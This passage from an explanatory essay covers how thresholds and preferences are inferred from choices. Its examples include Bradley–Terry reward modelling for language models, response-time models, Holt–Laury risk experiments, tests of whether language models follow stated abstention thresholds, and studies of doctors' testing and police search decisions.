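An observer who assumes symmetric noise will conclude that she prefers the safe payment. Yet the lottery's average utility is higher by about 0.05, because when she likes the lottery, she likes it a great deal. This ranking depends on setting the safe payment's utility to 1 on every occasion. If the lottery's utility is set to 1 on every occasion instead, her choices are the same, but the safe payment's average utility is higher by 0.91. The example shows that symmetry can fail in an ordinary model, but it is less clear that average utility shows what she "really" prefers.

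### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models usually learn preferences by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score s and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

The doctor's logistic model is a special case. Her two options are to treat and to withhold, and the difference between their scores is β(q − c).

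If people answered without error, comparisons would reveal only the order of the options. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and B to C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit these answers, but so do 100, 2 and 1. When people make random errors, how often they choose each option also reveals the distances between the scores. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the gaps are logit(0.73) = 1.0 and logit(0.95) = 2.9, so B is nearly three times as far from C as from A. These distances depend on the logistic curve, just as the doctor's c did.

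The more lopsided a comparison is, the less information each answer gives about the score gap. As the gap grows, the probability p of choosing A rises at the rate p(1 − p). A single answer, coded as 0 or 1, has a variance of p(1 − p). The information about the gap is the squared rate divided by the variance, so it also equals p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even comparison and 0.0099 for one that people answer the same way 99% of the time, about a twenty-fifth as much. The table gives the number of answers needed to estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.1.

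| Share preferring A | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10,101 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | 100,100 |

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) derive the corresponding result for whole reward functions in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two options' rewards widens.

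Perfectly even comparisons aren't always the most useful, though. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) simulated a learner that had 50 comparisons to find a person's favourite option. As the simulated preferences grew stronger, the learner first did better, because the favourite stood out more from the rest, and then worse, because nearly every answer became predictable.

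### Whether inconsistency means closeness

The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent answers as a sign that two options are close in value. In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" answers were less consistent than "much better" answers, as Bradley–Terry predicts. The researchers therefore tested their reward models only on the "much better" pairs. That makes sense for checking whether a model picks the right side, but under Bradley–Terry the pairs they dropped are the most informative about how far apart two options are in value.

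A more serious problem arises if the errors aren't random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback on language models and found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some annotators may have had no opinion and made one up on the spot. A fitted model will convert a 60–40 split among such people into a distance between two responses, even though the split gives no information about how far apart they are.

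### Strong preferences and unstable predictions

When one option almost always wins a comparison, the results give little information about how much better it is, so a model trained on such comparisons can make erratic predictions about pairs that nobody compared. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so an error in either estimate shifts the estimated gap between A and C by the same amount.

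Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) work through an example in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. In the training data, people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. Two models both learn the 2% exactly, but one learns 99.99% for the first pair and the other learns 98.01%. The difference looks trivial, yet the score gaps are 9.2 and 3.9. Adding the gap of −3.9 between B and C leaves 5.3 for one model and almost nothing for the other. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model predicts that people will prefer A to C 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts an even split. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first prediction, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

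More data helps only slowly. If the true rate of preferring A to B were 98.01%, there would still be a 13% chance that 100 people in a row preferred A. An observer would expect to see the same result if the rate were 99.99%.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, fixing the preference for one pair at 99% and varying the preference for a second from 0 to 100% in five-point steps. The training data never compared the third pair. The model's preference on that pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some of the large swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, and they could only conjecture that existing biases or training difficulties were responsible. The experiment confirms that such models can be unstable, but it is weaker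 evidence that the Bradley–Terry formula explains when the instability occurs.

They describe a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully and weakening them to make the model more stable. Rankings of three or more options reduce the sensitivity but cost more to collect.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so their response times can reveal differences in strength that their choices don't show. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* offers some direct evidence by estimating discount rates from response times alone, for participants who chose between money now and a different sum later. The results were nearly identical to estimates based on the participants' choices.

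The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at a or −a and the person chooses. The average speed of the build-up, or drift, is the difference in utility, v. The model gives

- P(choosing the better option) = σ(2av)
- mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. With a = 1, they come out as follows.

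| Difference in utility, v | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

Doubling v from 3 to 6 has almost no visible effect on choices but halves the decision time. If choices are coded as 1 and −1, the mean choice divided by the mean time is exactly v/a. Sawarni and colleagues use this relationship to reduce the growth in error from exponential to polynomial. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that decision times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Its tests used three datasets of real choices, but the learner received simulated answers from a diffusion model fitted to each participant. The tests therefore show how much decision times would help if the model were right, but not how well the model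 describes people.

Response times could in principle reveal c even from clear cases without errors. If the drift is proportional to q − c, its size is proportional to c for a clearly healthy patient and to 1 − c for a clear heart attack. When errors are very rare, mean decision time is inversely proportional to the size of the drift. A doctor with c = 0.1 would then take nine times as long to dismiss a healthy patient as to treat a sick one, for example 9 seconds compared with 1 second. This prediction is as fragile as the one about error rates. If reading the chart adds 30 seconds to both times, the observer sees 39 and 31 seconds, and an uncorrected calculation gives c = 31/70, or 0.44. A doctor might also recognise one condition faster than the other for reasons unrelated to the loss function.

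Alós-Ferrer and colleagues need much weaker assumptions. They suppose only that a decision is faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger, without specifying how much faster. An observer can then infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, she chose x at least as often as y within that limit. This test prevents the mistaken inference in the lottery example. She chooses the safe payment 60% of the time, but the fastest fifth or so of her decisions are all choices of the lottery, so the observer can infer neither preference.

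Response times can also replace the assumption of a logistic curve, provided that the noise is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair. Suppose a person chooses x over z 90% of the time and y over z 75% of the time, but has not been asked to choose between x and y. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose x over y 75% of the time. The method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first finds the time within which she makes two-thirds of her choices of y over z. If she makes 70% of her choices of x over z within that time, the method predicts that she will choose x over y 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, of the time. Asking her to choose between x and y would test the two predictions.

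### Mixed groups and slow readers

Training data for language models usually combine answers from many anonymous people, who may disagree. Suppose three-quarters of them slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and the rest strongly prefer B (v = −3). With a = 1, A wins 55% of the comparisons, although B's average utility is higher by 0.375. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times can recover the average preference, even if each person answers only once. In this example, the people who strongly prefer B take about a third as long to answer as the others.

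The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. If the people who prefer B are hastier, the method will overestimate the strength of their preference. The method also assumes that utilities are comparable between people, which no record of choices can establish. On a dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, the method did as well as one that was given the height of the barrier, while an estimate from choices alone levelled off at the wrong answer. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

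Response times may be less informative for long texts than for simple choices between sums of money, because people spend most of the time reading. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning the strength of preferences, therefore compares times only when they come from the same annotator and from texts of similar length. Length still didn't account for all the variation in times. The researchers also asked annotators how strong their preferences were. The answers helped, but less than a measure of agreement between annotators.

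## Laboratory experiments with known probabilities

In a hospital, the observer has to estimate each patient's risk and hope that the doctor's estimate is the same. An experimenter can instead use a die, so that everyone knows a certain result has a 30% chance. This satisfies the first assumption of the basic model and makes the second much more plausible. The experimenter also chooses the cases and so doesn't have to wait for borderline ones.

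### Ten choices between two lotteries

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave participants a list of ten choices between a safer lottery, A, and a riskier one, B. Each lottery had a higher and a lower prize.

| | Lower prize | Higher prize |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Lottery B | $0.10 | $3.85 |

In the first row of the list, the higher prize has a 10% chance in both lotteries. The chance rises by ten percentage points with each row and reaches 100% in the tenth. Participants chose one lottery in every row, and the experimenters then picked a row at random and played the lottery chosen there for money.

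The prizes work like the doctor's table of losses, with B as the "yes" decision. If the lower prize comes up, a participant who chose B gets $0.10 instead of $1.60. If the higher prize comes up, a participant who chose A gets $2.00 instead of $3.85. Writing u for the participant's utility from a sum of money, the threshold is

c = [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / ([u(1.60) − u(0.10)] + [u(3.85) − u(2.00)])

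For somebody who cares only about average winnings, c is 1.50/3.35, or 0.45. She chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth, where the chance of the higher prize is 50%.

Suppose another participant chooses A six times and then B four times. Her c is above 0.6 and at most 0.7, so she considers dropping from $1.60 to $0.10 between 1.5 and 2.3 times as bad as missing the rise from $2.00 to $3.85, even though the drop is smaller in dollars. Economists call this risk aversion and often measure it with a coefficient r, assuming that the utility of x dollars is u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). With r = 0, every dollar counts equally, and with r = 0.5, utility grows with the square root of the amount. Six choices of A correspond to an r between 0.41 and 0.68. Unlike the interval for c, which assumes only that she maximizes expected utility, this interval also depends on the formula chosen for u.

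Ten answers place c in an interval 0.1 wide, so the interval's midpoint is within 0.05 of c. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem requires 74 random patients for the same precision with 95% confidence, even when risks are spread evenly. An experimenter who chose each row based on the previous answer would need at most four questions if the participant made no mistakes.

The correct choice is clear in the tenth row. The higher prize is certain, so the choice is between $2.00 and $3.85, and everyone who prefers more money to less should take B. A participant's choice in this row can show whether she understood the task, but not her attitude to risk. Only two people chose A in this row, both in a round where the prizes were 20 times as large but imaginary.

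### Where people switched

The table shows how often participants in Holt and Laury's experiment chose A with small prizes and with prizes 20 times as large. The small-prize figures average two rounds, one at the start of the session and one at the end.

| Choices of A | c lies between | Small prizes | 20 times larger, paid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 and 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 1% | 1% |
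| 3 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.8 and 0.9 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | 0.9 and 1 | 1% | 6% |

Even with only a few dollars at stake, about two-thirds of participants chose A more often than someone who cared only about average winnings would have. The middle rows distinguish participants from one another, because nearly everyone made the same choices in the first two rows and the last. A list of only those three rows would have put almost all participants in one group.

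In the first round, 28 of 212 people went back to A after choosing B, which no single c can explain. Most of them still had a clear division between a run of As and a run of Bs, so Holt and Laury used the total number of As as the measure. They noticed that participants often filled in the top and bottom of the list first, and were more likely to cross out and change answers near their switching point.

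### The same people with more at stake

If the formula for u is right, participants should switch at the same row when every prize is multiplied by 20, because this multiplies each utility difference in the expression for c by a common factor, which cancels. But when the larger prizes were paid in real money, 84 of the 150 participants chose A more often than before, and only 20 chose it less often.

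Holt and Laury then ran smaller, expensive sessions with prizes 50 and 90 times the original size. This table gives the average number of times people chose A, among those who made both real and imaginary choices.

| Prizes multiplied by | People | Small prizes, first round | Large imaginary prizes | Large cash prizes | Small prizes, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
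| 50 | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The larger cash prizes always came after an earlier round, so practice could have affected the results. But the averages fell almost to their earlier level when the small prizes returned, which practice alone wouldn't explain. According to *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, several later experiments also found that larger prizes increase risk aversion in this task.

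In the sessions with the largest prizes, B paid either $346.50 or $9, and A paid at least $144. Six of the 18 participants chose B only in the last row, where it was certain to pay the larger prize. The list gives a lower limit of 0.9 for their c but no useful upper limit, because it has no rows between 90% and 100%. These participants considered getting $9 instead of $144 more than nine times as bad as missing the larger prize, and their choices don't rule out 90 times as bad.

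Holt and Laury found a more flexible utility function that fits all the cash rounds reasonably well. Under this function, relative risk aversion, which r measures, rises from about 0.3 for $2 to 1.2 for $180. The simpler functions extrapolate badly. One that correctly predicts about five choices of A for small prizes predicts nine for prizes 20 times larger, but the actual average was six. An observer who wants to apply a threshold measured at one level of stakes to another therefore needs evidence, or a strong assumption, about how the threshold changes with the stakes.

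### Aiming at a target

Experiments on movement try to recover the shape of a whole loss function, as the forecasting studies do, whereas a lottery list finds one threshold. A person reaching for a target can't control exactly where her hand will land, so she has to decide where to aim. The best place to aim depends on whether she wants to hit the target as often as possible, minimize her average error, or minimize her average squared error.

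Random errors alone don't distinguish these aims. Suppose that half the time her hand lands where she aims, and otherwise it lands 1 cm to the left or right with equal probability. Aiming straight at the target is best under all three loss functions, so her choice of aim can't reveal which one she has, even though the outcome of every attempt is uncertain.

Skewed errors distinguish between loss functions. In a hypothetical experiment, the experimenter shifts each of a participant's reaches to the right by 0 cm (40% of the time), 1 cm (30%) or 4 cm (30%). The participant can compensate by aiming to the left.

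| Aim to the left of the target by | Chance of an exact hit | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 40% | 1.5 | 5.10 |
| 1 cm | 30% | 1.3 | 3.10 |
| 1.5 cm | 0% | 1.5 | 2.85 |

Aiming at the target, with no correction, gives the most hits. A correction of 1 cm gives the smallest average error, and 1.5 cm gives the smallest average squared error. These three corrections are the mode, median and mean of the shifts, which are equal when the shifts are symmetric around a single peak.

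*Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* used skewed shifts in a reaching task. When participants could see how far they had missed, they aimed where the average squared error was approximately smallest. When they learned only whether they had hit the target, they maximised their hits. With both kinds of feedback, they kept the squared error small even though this meant fewer hits. The shifts covered only about 3 cm, and some evidence suggests that over a wider range people give large errors less weight than squaring would.

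So the same people, or at least people from the same pool, appear to have different loss functions depending on what they see after each attempt. *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* reports a similar result for participants reproducing time intervals. In the first two experiments, the feedback measured errors on a skewed scale, and the loss function that best explained the responses had the same skew. When a new group received feedback on a standard scale, the standard loss function best explained the responses of four of the six participants, and nobody seemed to use the skewed one. It is reassuring that the method recovers a loss function the experimenter has supplied, but the results are less encouraging for anyone hoping to discover the loss function that people bring with them.

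The experimenter knows the shifts in these tasks, but participants have to learn them by practice. They may learn them badly, which would again confound their beliefs with their losses. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* found large, systematic differences between people's actual movement errors and the errors they expected, as inferred from their choices.

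### Which choices do people find informative?

In the experiments described so far, the observer was a researcher. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011), in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, made their participants the observers to find out whether ordinary people also learn less from choices that anybody would make.

Each of 43 students received 47 cards. Each card showed a person's choice between bags of sweets, which held up to five kinds of sweet in all. The chosen bag always contained a target sweet, x. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked x. If someone takes a bag with only x and leaves a bag with four other sweets, they probably like x a lot. Choosing a bag of four sweets that includes x over a bag with one other sweet is much weaker evidence that they like x, since nearly everyone would do it.

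The researchers' main model assumes that people choose with random errors, like the logistic doctor, and that a bag's utility is the sum of its sweets' utilities. If every sweet had a utility of 1, a person would take one sweet over four only 5% of the time. An observer who sees that rare choice has good reason to think that x is worth more than the others. The model estimates how much more with Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that almost everybody likes sweets.

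Jern and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the cards:

- by the expected utility of x, given the choice
- by the probability that x is the person's favourite, given the choice
- by how likely the choice would be if x were the favourite
- by how surprising the choice is

The first two rankings differed from the students' average ranking by only 2.3 places per card, compared with 7.0 for surprise alone and 17.8 for the third method. Surprise fails when x is in every bag, because picking one of four such bags is fairly surprising but can't show whether the person likes x. The third method fails when there is only one bag, because someone who loved x would certainly take it, but so would someone who didn't.

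The students mostly avoided the third method's mistake of treating a clear case as evidence about c. They placed all 13 uninformative cards below the other 34, though they didn't treat the 13 as exactly equal.

The students might have been following simple rules, such as counting the sweets in the chosen bag. To test this, Jern and colleagues built models from ten such features. For most students, these models needed at least four features to do as well as the first method. No weighted sum of all ten features could match the rankings of 14 students.

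The results were less clear when sets of electric shocks replaced the bags of sweets and 42 other students judged which shock the person found most tolerable. The obvious decision was now to choose one shock over four. The best of the four methods was off by 4.3 places. Of the 29 students whose rankings fell into groups, 20 were in groups that best fitted one of the first two methods, and the other nine followed something closer to simple rules.

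The choosers on the cards were imaginary, so the experiment can't show whether the students' conclusions were correct. It also involved no probabilities. A choice is "obvious" here if most people's tastes would lead them to make it, which is a weaker condition than certainty about the correct decision. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, again report a close match between the model and people's rankings of 47 choices.

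### Telling a language model the odds

Researchers can ask a language model the same kind of question by stating a probability and a scoring rule in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. A wrong answer therefore loses t points compared with abstaining, and abstaining when the answer would have been right loses 1 − t. This sets c equal to t, so a model that follows the rule answers only when its probability of being right exceeds t.

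Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. In one test, the prompt showed a model its own answer to a question and stated the probability that the answer was correct, from 20% to 95%. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should stop a model from giving answers with a stated probability between 60% and 85%, and should change nothing at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon's measure compares these two groups of probabilities, and is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores t. The average was 0.037. A model that switched from abstaining to answering around the right probability, but gradually, could also score well below 1, so Moon estimated the switching points separately. When t rose by 0.40, they rose by only between 0.07 and 0.31 in two of the four model families. In a third, Tulu 3, they fell, and were below 20% throughout.

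Removing the question and leaving only the numbers raised the average to 0.182. Tulu 3's scores rose from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. A threshold measured with bare numbers would therefore have poorly predicted what these models did when given a question.

Moon also let the models answer 500 factual questions without telling them how likely they were to be right. With t fixed at 0.75, the wording strongly affected how often they abstained.

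| How the prompt described the rule | Average share of questions on which models abstained |
|---|---|
| original wording | 20% |
| original wording, plus an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
| the same rule as penalty points | 24% |
| two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |

Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made abstention more common, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points under the original wording and by 0.8 points with the extra instruction. An observer who saw the rate go from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models now assigned a much greater loss to wrong answers, when only the reply format had changed.

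The near-constant rate with the extra instruction could also mean that the models gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, since they would then abstain at all the thresholds. But those beliefs would be too pessimistic. After Moon adjusted the models' own confidence scores to match how often they were right, 46% of the questions scored above 50%, and the models got 71% of those right.

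Two of the larger models in Moon's study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 in the test with stated probabilities. Yet with the extra instruction, their abstention rate on the factual questions rose by only about three points when t went from 0.5 to 0.9. None of the models was a frontier system.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) got better results from more capable models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave each model 1,248 descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate query, they asked what the patient should do. From the two answers, they inferred the weight each model's answers gave to a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. They then repeated the test with prompts that specified this relative weight.

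GPT-5.4 followed the specified ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models needed reasoning to do so, and without it their thresholds hardly moved. Two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the prompt made a missed emergency 100 times or one-tenth as bad as an unnecessary referral. These models' thresholds were similar when the prompt stated the target as a probability instead of a ratio.

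When the prompt specified no ratio, the inferred ratio varied a good deal between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A single c for a model would therefore be misleading, even if the observer had estimated it perfectly in one setting. These probabilities also came from the models rather than the experimenters, so the inferred ratio will be wrong if a model states one probability and acts on another, as it would be for a doctor who did the same.

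### Described and experienced risks

People's thresholds also depend on how an experimenter asks about them. Holt and Laury note that in earlier research, the most people said they would pay for a lottery implied risk aversion, but the lowest price at which they would sell the same lottery implied that they were neutral about risk or even liked it. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compared Holt and Laury's list with another choice-based method and found that the two differ considerably in how they rank people by risk aversion. If the order of two people can change with the method, neither method measures a fixed trait very accurately.

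A participant in a lottery experiment reads that a risk is 5%, but a doctor may know it only from the patients she has seen. If ten patients each have a 5% risk of a heart attack, there is a 60% chance that none of them is having one. A doctor who relied on those ten cases might well treat the risk as negligible. If one of the ten had a heart attack, she might put the risk at 10%. Psychologists call the difference between decisions from stated odds and decisions from experience the description–experience gap. Because of this gap, a doctor whose c is 0.04 could treat every patient whose chart shows a 5% risk but send similar patients home when she has to judge the risk herself.

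An experimenter could replace the lotteries with ten descriptions of patients whose stated risks ran from 1% to 20%, and find the lowest risk at which a doctor chose to treat. That would measure a threshold for heart attacks instead of one for small sums of money. But the patients would still be imaginary, and Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious only when the large prizes were real.

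## Field data on doctors, police and judges

Doctors, police officers and judges make decisions with real consequences, so an observer who studies their records doesn't have to wonder whether imaginary patients or small prizes distorted the choices. But the observer again has to estimate the probabilities, from files that may leave out what the decision-maker saw. The observer also often learns the correct decision in only some cases. For example, a search shows whether a driver was carrying drugs, but the records don't show whether drivers who weren't searched were carrying any.

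### An accepted rule for cervical screening

The early applications of inverse decision theory examined a rule that doctors generally accept, not the choices of individual doctors. The standard of care for precancerous lesions of the cervix begins with a Pap smear. If the smear is positive, a doctor examines the cervix under magnification (a colposcopy). If that is positive too, the doctor takes a biopsy, and treats the woman only if the biopsy is positive. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, assumed that this sequence was optimal and inferred the costs and losses that would make it so. They took the tests' accuracy from the medical literature and a sample of 624 women.

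If the standard sequence is optimal, it does at least as well as every alternative, and each comparison limits what the losses can be. In an invented example, a biopsy has a loss of 1 and is never wrong. Treating a healthy woman adds a loss of L, and leaving a lesion untreated adds a loss of M. Lesions are present in 30% of women with a positive colposcopy and 5% of those with a negative one.

- Treating every woman with a positive colposcopy, without a biopsy, would save 1 per woman and add an average loss of 0.7L. The biopsy is worthwhile only if L is at least 1.4.
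- Sending those women home would save 1 and add 0.3M, so M must be at least 3.3.
- Taking biopsies from women with a negative colposcopy would cost 1 and prevent an average loss of 0.05M. Since doctors don't do this, M must be at most 20.

Within these limits, M can be anything from 3.3 to 20 and L can be anything from 1.4 upwards, so the ratio L/M is at least 0.07 and has no upper limit. A larger sample of women would make the 30% and the 5% more precise, and therefore the limits too. It still wouldn't identify a single pair of losses, because the colposcopy sorts women into only two levels of risk and the rule treats everyone at the same level alike.

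The fuller model of Swartz and colleagues produced limits of the same kind. Skipping the biopsy would be better than the standard of care if the net loss from treating a healthy woman were less than 1.4 times the cost of the biopsy. The ratio of the cost of needless treatment to the benefit of needed treatment was at least 0.0862. If we read those two quantities as the extra harms in the doctor's table, c is at least 0.079, and a missed lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as a needless treatment. A lower limit on cost relative to benefit is an upper limit on benefit relative to cost, so the result doesn't support the researchers' inference that the standard of care offers a large benefit relative to its cost.

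All of these limits depend on the assumption that the accepted rule is optimal. In 2006, Swartz and colleagues found evidence supporting the standard of care. In 2007, the same five researchers concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues) that the standard of care was probably not optimal. They preferred a rule that requires a confirmatory biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear. Their data came from women attending routine screening and women whom doctors had referred after a positive smear. At least two readings of each biopsy determined whether a woman had no disease, low-grade disease or high-grade disease.

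According to Davies and colleagues, an observer who trusts the rule can use the method to learn about the losses, and one who doubts the rule can use it to check whether the region contains any reasonable losses. But the second use requires the observer to know from some other source which losses are reasonable, because losses inferred by trusting the rule can't also be used to test it.

### Testing for heart attacks

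*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied how emergency room doctors at a large, highly ranked hospital decided which patients to test for a new blockage in the coronary arteries. The data covered 246,265 visits between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, an invasive procedure that can show a blockage directly, after 2.9% of these visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% received a stent or bypass surgery, which the study counted as a positive result.

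The researchers trained an algorithm on some of the patients to predict whether a test would be positive, using 16,405 characteristics available at the start of the visit. They then sorted the remaining patients by predicted risk and looked at what had happened to them.

The predictions worked well for patients whom doctors had tested. In the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, 1% tested positive, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained, while testing the highest-risk fifth cost about $46,000. The average across all tests was about $90,000, below the $150,000 limit that analysts commonly accept, but 62% of the tests exceeded that limit.

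Doctors also left many patients untested who appeared to be at high risk. They tested only 38% of the group with the highest predicted risk. This could have been good judgment, because doctors could use a patient's appearance and ECG, which were not in the algorithm's data. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for each of the highest-risk untested patients. If the original predictions had been right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced ten times as many positive results as doctors had found.

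The study therefore relied on what happened to untested patients in the next 30 days. Overall, 1.1% of them died or had a serious heart problem, but the rate was 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when this risk reaches 2%.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit

Under the threshold rule, in any group of patients an observer chooses, those the doctor tests have an average risk of at least c and those she doesn't test have an average risk below c. This holds even if she uses information that isn't in the records. An observer can therefore reject a single threshold by finding a group of untested patients with a higher average risk than some group of tested ones.

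The hospital's doctors appear to break this rule by a wide margin, but the two groups must be compared on a common scale because the study measured positive tests in tested patients and later illness or death in untested ones. Among untested patients whose predicted risk put the cost of testing at $150,000 per year of life gained, at least 3.4% had an event within 30 days. The rate in the highest-risk untested group was more than four times as high. Yet doctors tested low-risk patients at a cost per year of life gained that was nine times the $150,000 benchmark.

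Payment for each test can't explain both findings. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor who profits from testing behaves as if her threshold were lower. If she judges risks correctly, she will test too many low-risk patients but won't leave high-risk ones untested.

A loss function that varies between patients could explain the pattern, if the untested patients were too frail to benefit from treatment. The researchers excluded patients with recorded signs of frailty, and the high-risk untested patients who remained had an average age of 58.5, close to the tested patients' 57.8. The pattern could also arise because the data combine the decisions of many doctors, some of whom might have a very low c and others a very high one. But neither frailty nor a high c for invasive testing would stop a doctor who suspected a blockage from ordering an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Many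 of the high-risk untested patients didn't get one, so their doctors seem to have overlooked the risk.

Differences in staffing gave a further check, because some shifts tested more than others and a patient's shift depended on when they arrived. More testing had no statistically significant effect on patients' health on average. Among patients with high predicted risk, however, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points (32%) less likely to die in the next year.

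Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that predicting doctors' testing decisions took a much simpler risk model than predicting the test results. Doctors also gave too much weight to prominent or typical symptoms, especially chest pain. Like the doctor who ignored arm pain, they used too little of the evidence. An observer who attributed the excess tests to a low c instead of these mistakes might recommend making testing less profitable. That could also reduce testing of high-risk patients, since doctors on the hospital's low-testing shifts tested fewer of them as well as fewer low-risk patients.

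### Success rates of police searches

Observers have also used thresholds to look for discrimination. Police officers who stop a car may search it if they suspect that the driver is carrying contraband, such as drugs or weapons. Searching is the "yes" decision, and c is the loss from searching an innocent driver. If officers search Black drivers when the risk of contraband is at least 5%, but white drivers only when it is at least 15%, they consider a fruitless search of a Black driver less serious, relative to missed contraband, than a fruitless search of a white driver.

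The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares success rates across groups. If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers appear to be searching that group on weaker evidence. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this reasoning fails. Each driver in group A has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each driver in group B has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches succeed 75% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so the outcome test suggests discrimination against group B, even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

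The success rate is an average over all the drivers whom officers search, while the threshold concerns only the least suspicious of them. In this example no drivers are near the threshold, so the officers' decisions show only that c is above 0.01 and at most 0.75 for group A, and above 0.01 and at most 0.5 for group B. Officers with thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.05 for group B would discriminate heavily against group B but make the same searches, so the outcome test would be right about them only by luck.

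Benchmarking, which compares how often officers search each group, can mislead because one group may include more drivers who give grounds for suspicion. Even when comparisons of search rates and success rates agree, both can be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with smoothly spread risks and identical search and success rates.

| | Search threshold | Drivers searched | Successful searches |
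|---|---|---|---|
| Red drivers, both situations | 30% | 71% | 39% |
| Blue drivers, situation 1 | 35% | 64% | 44% |
| Blue drivers, situation 2 | 25% | 64% | 44% |

In both situations, officers search red drivers more often, but those searches turn up something less often. The officers discriminate against red drivers in situation 1 and against blue drivers in situation 2. Blue drivers' risks are more spread out in situation 2, so officers can rule out more of them and are more often right about the rest.

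### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test to estimate the thresholds themselves. They assume that each driver's risk of carrying contraband, as the officer sees it, is a random draw from a distribution for drivers of that race in that police department. In their model, the officer searches if the risk is at least the department's threshold for that race, and then finds contraband with a probability equal to the risk. Since the distribution covers everything the officer noticed, the observer doesn't need a record of details such as how nervous each driver looked.

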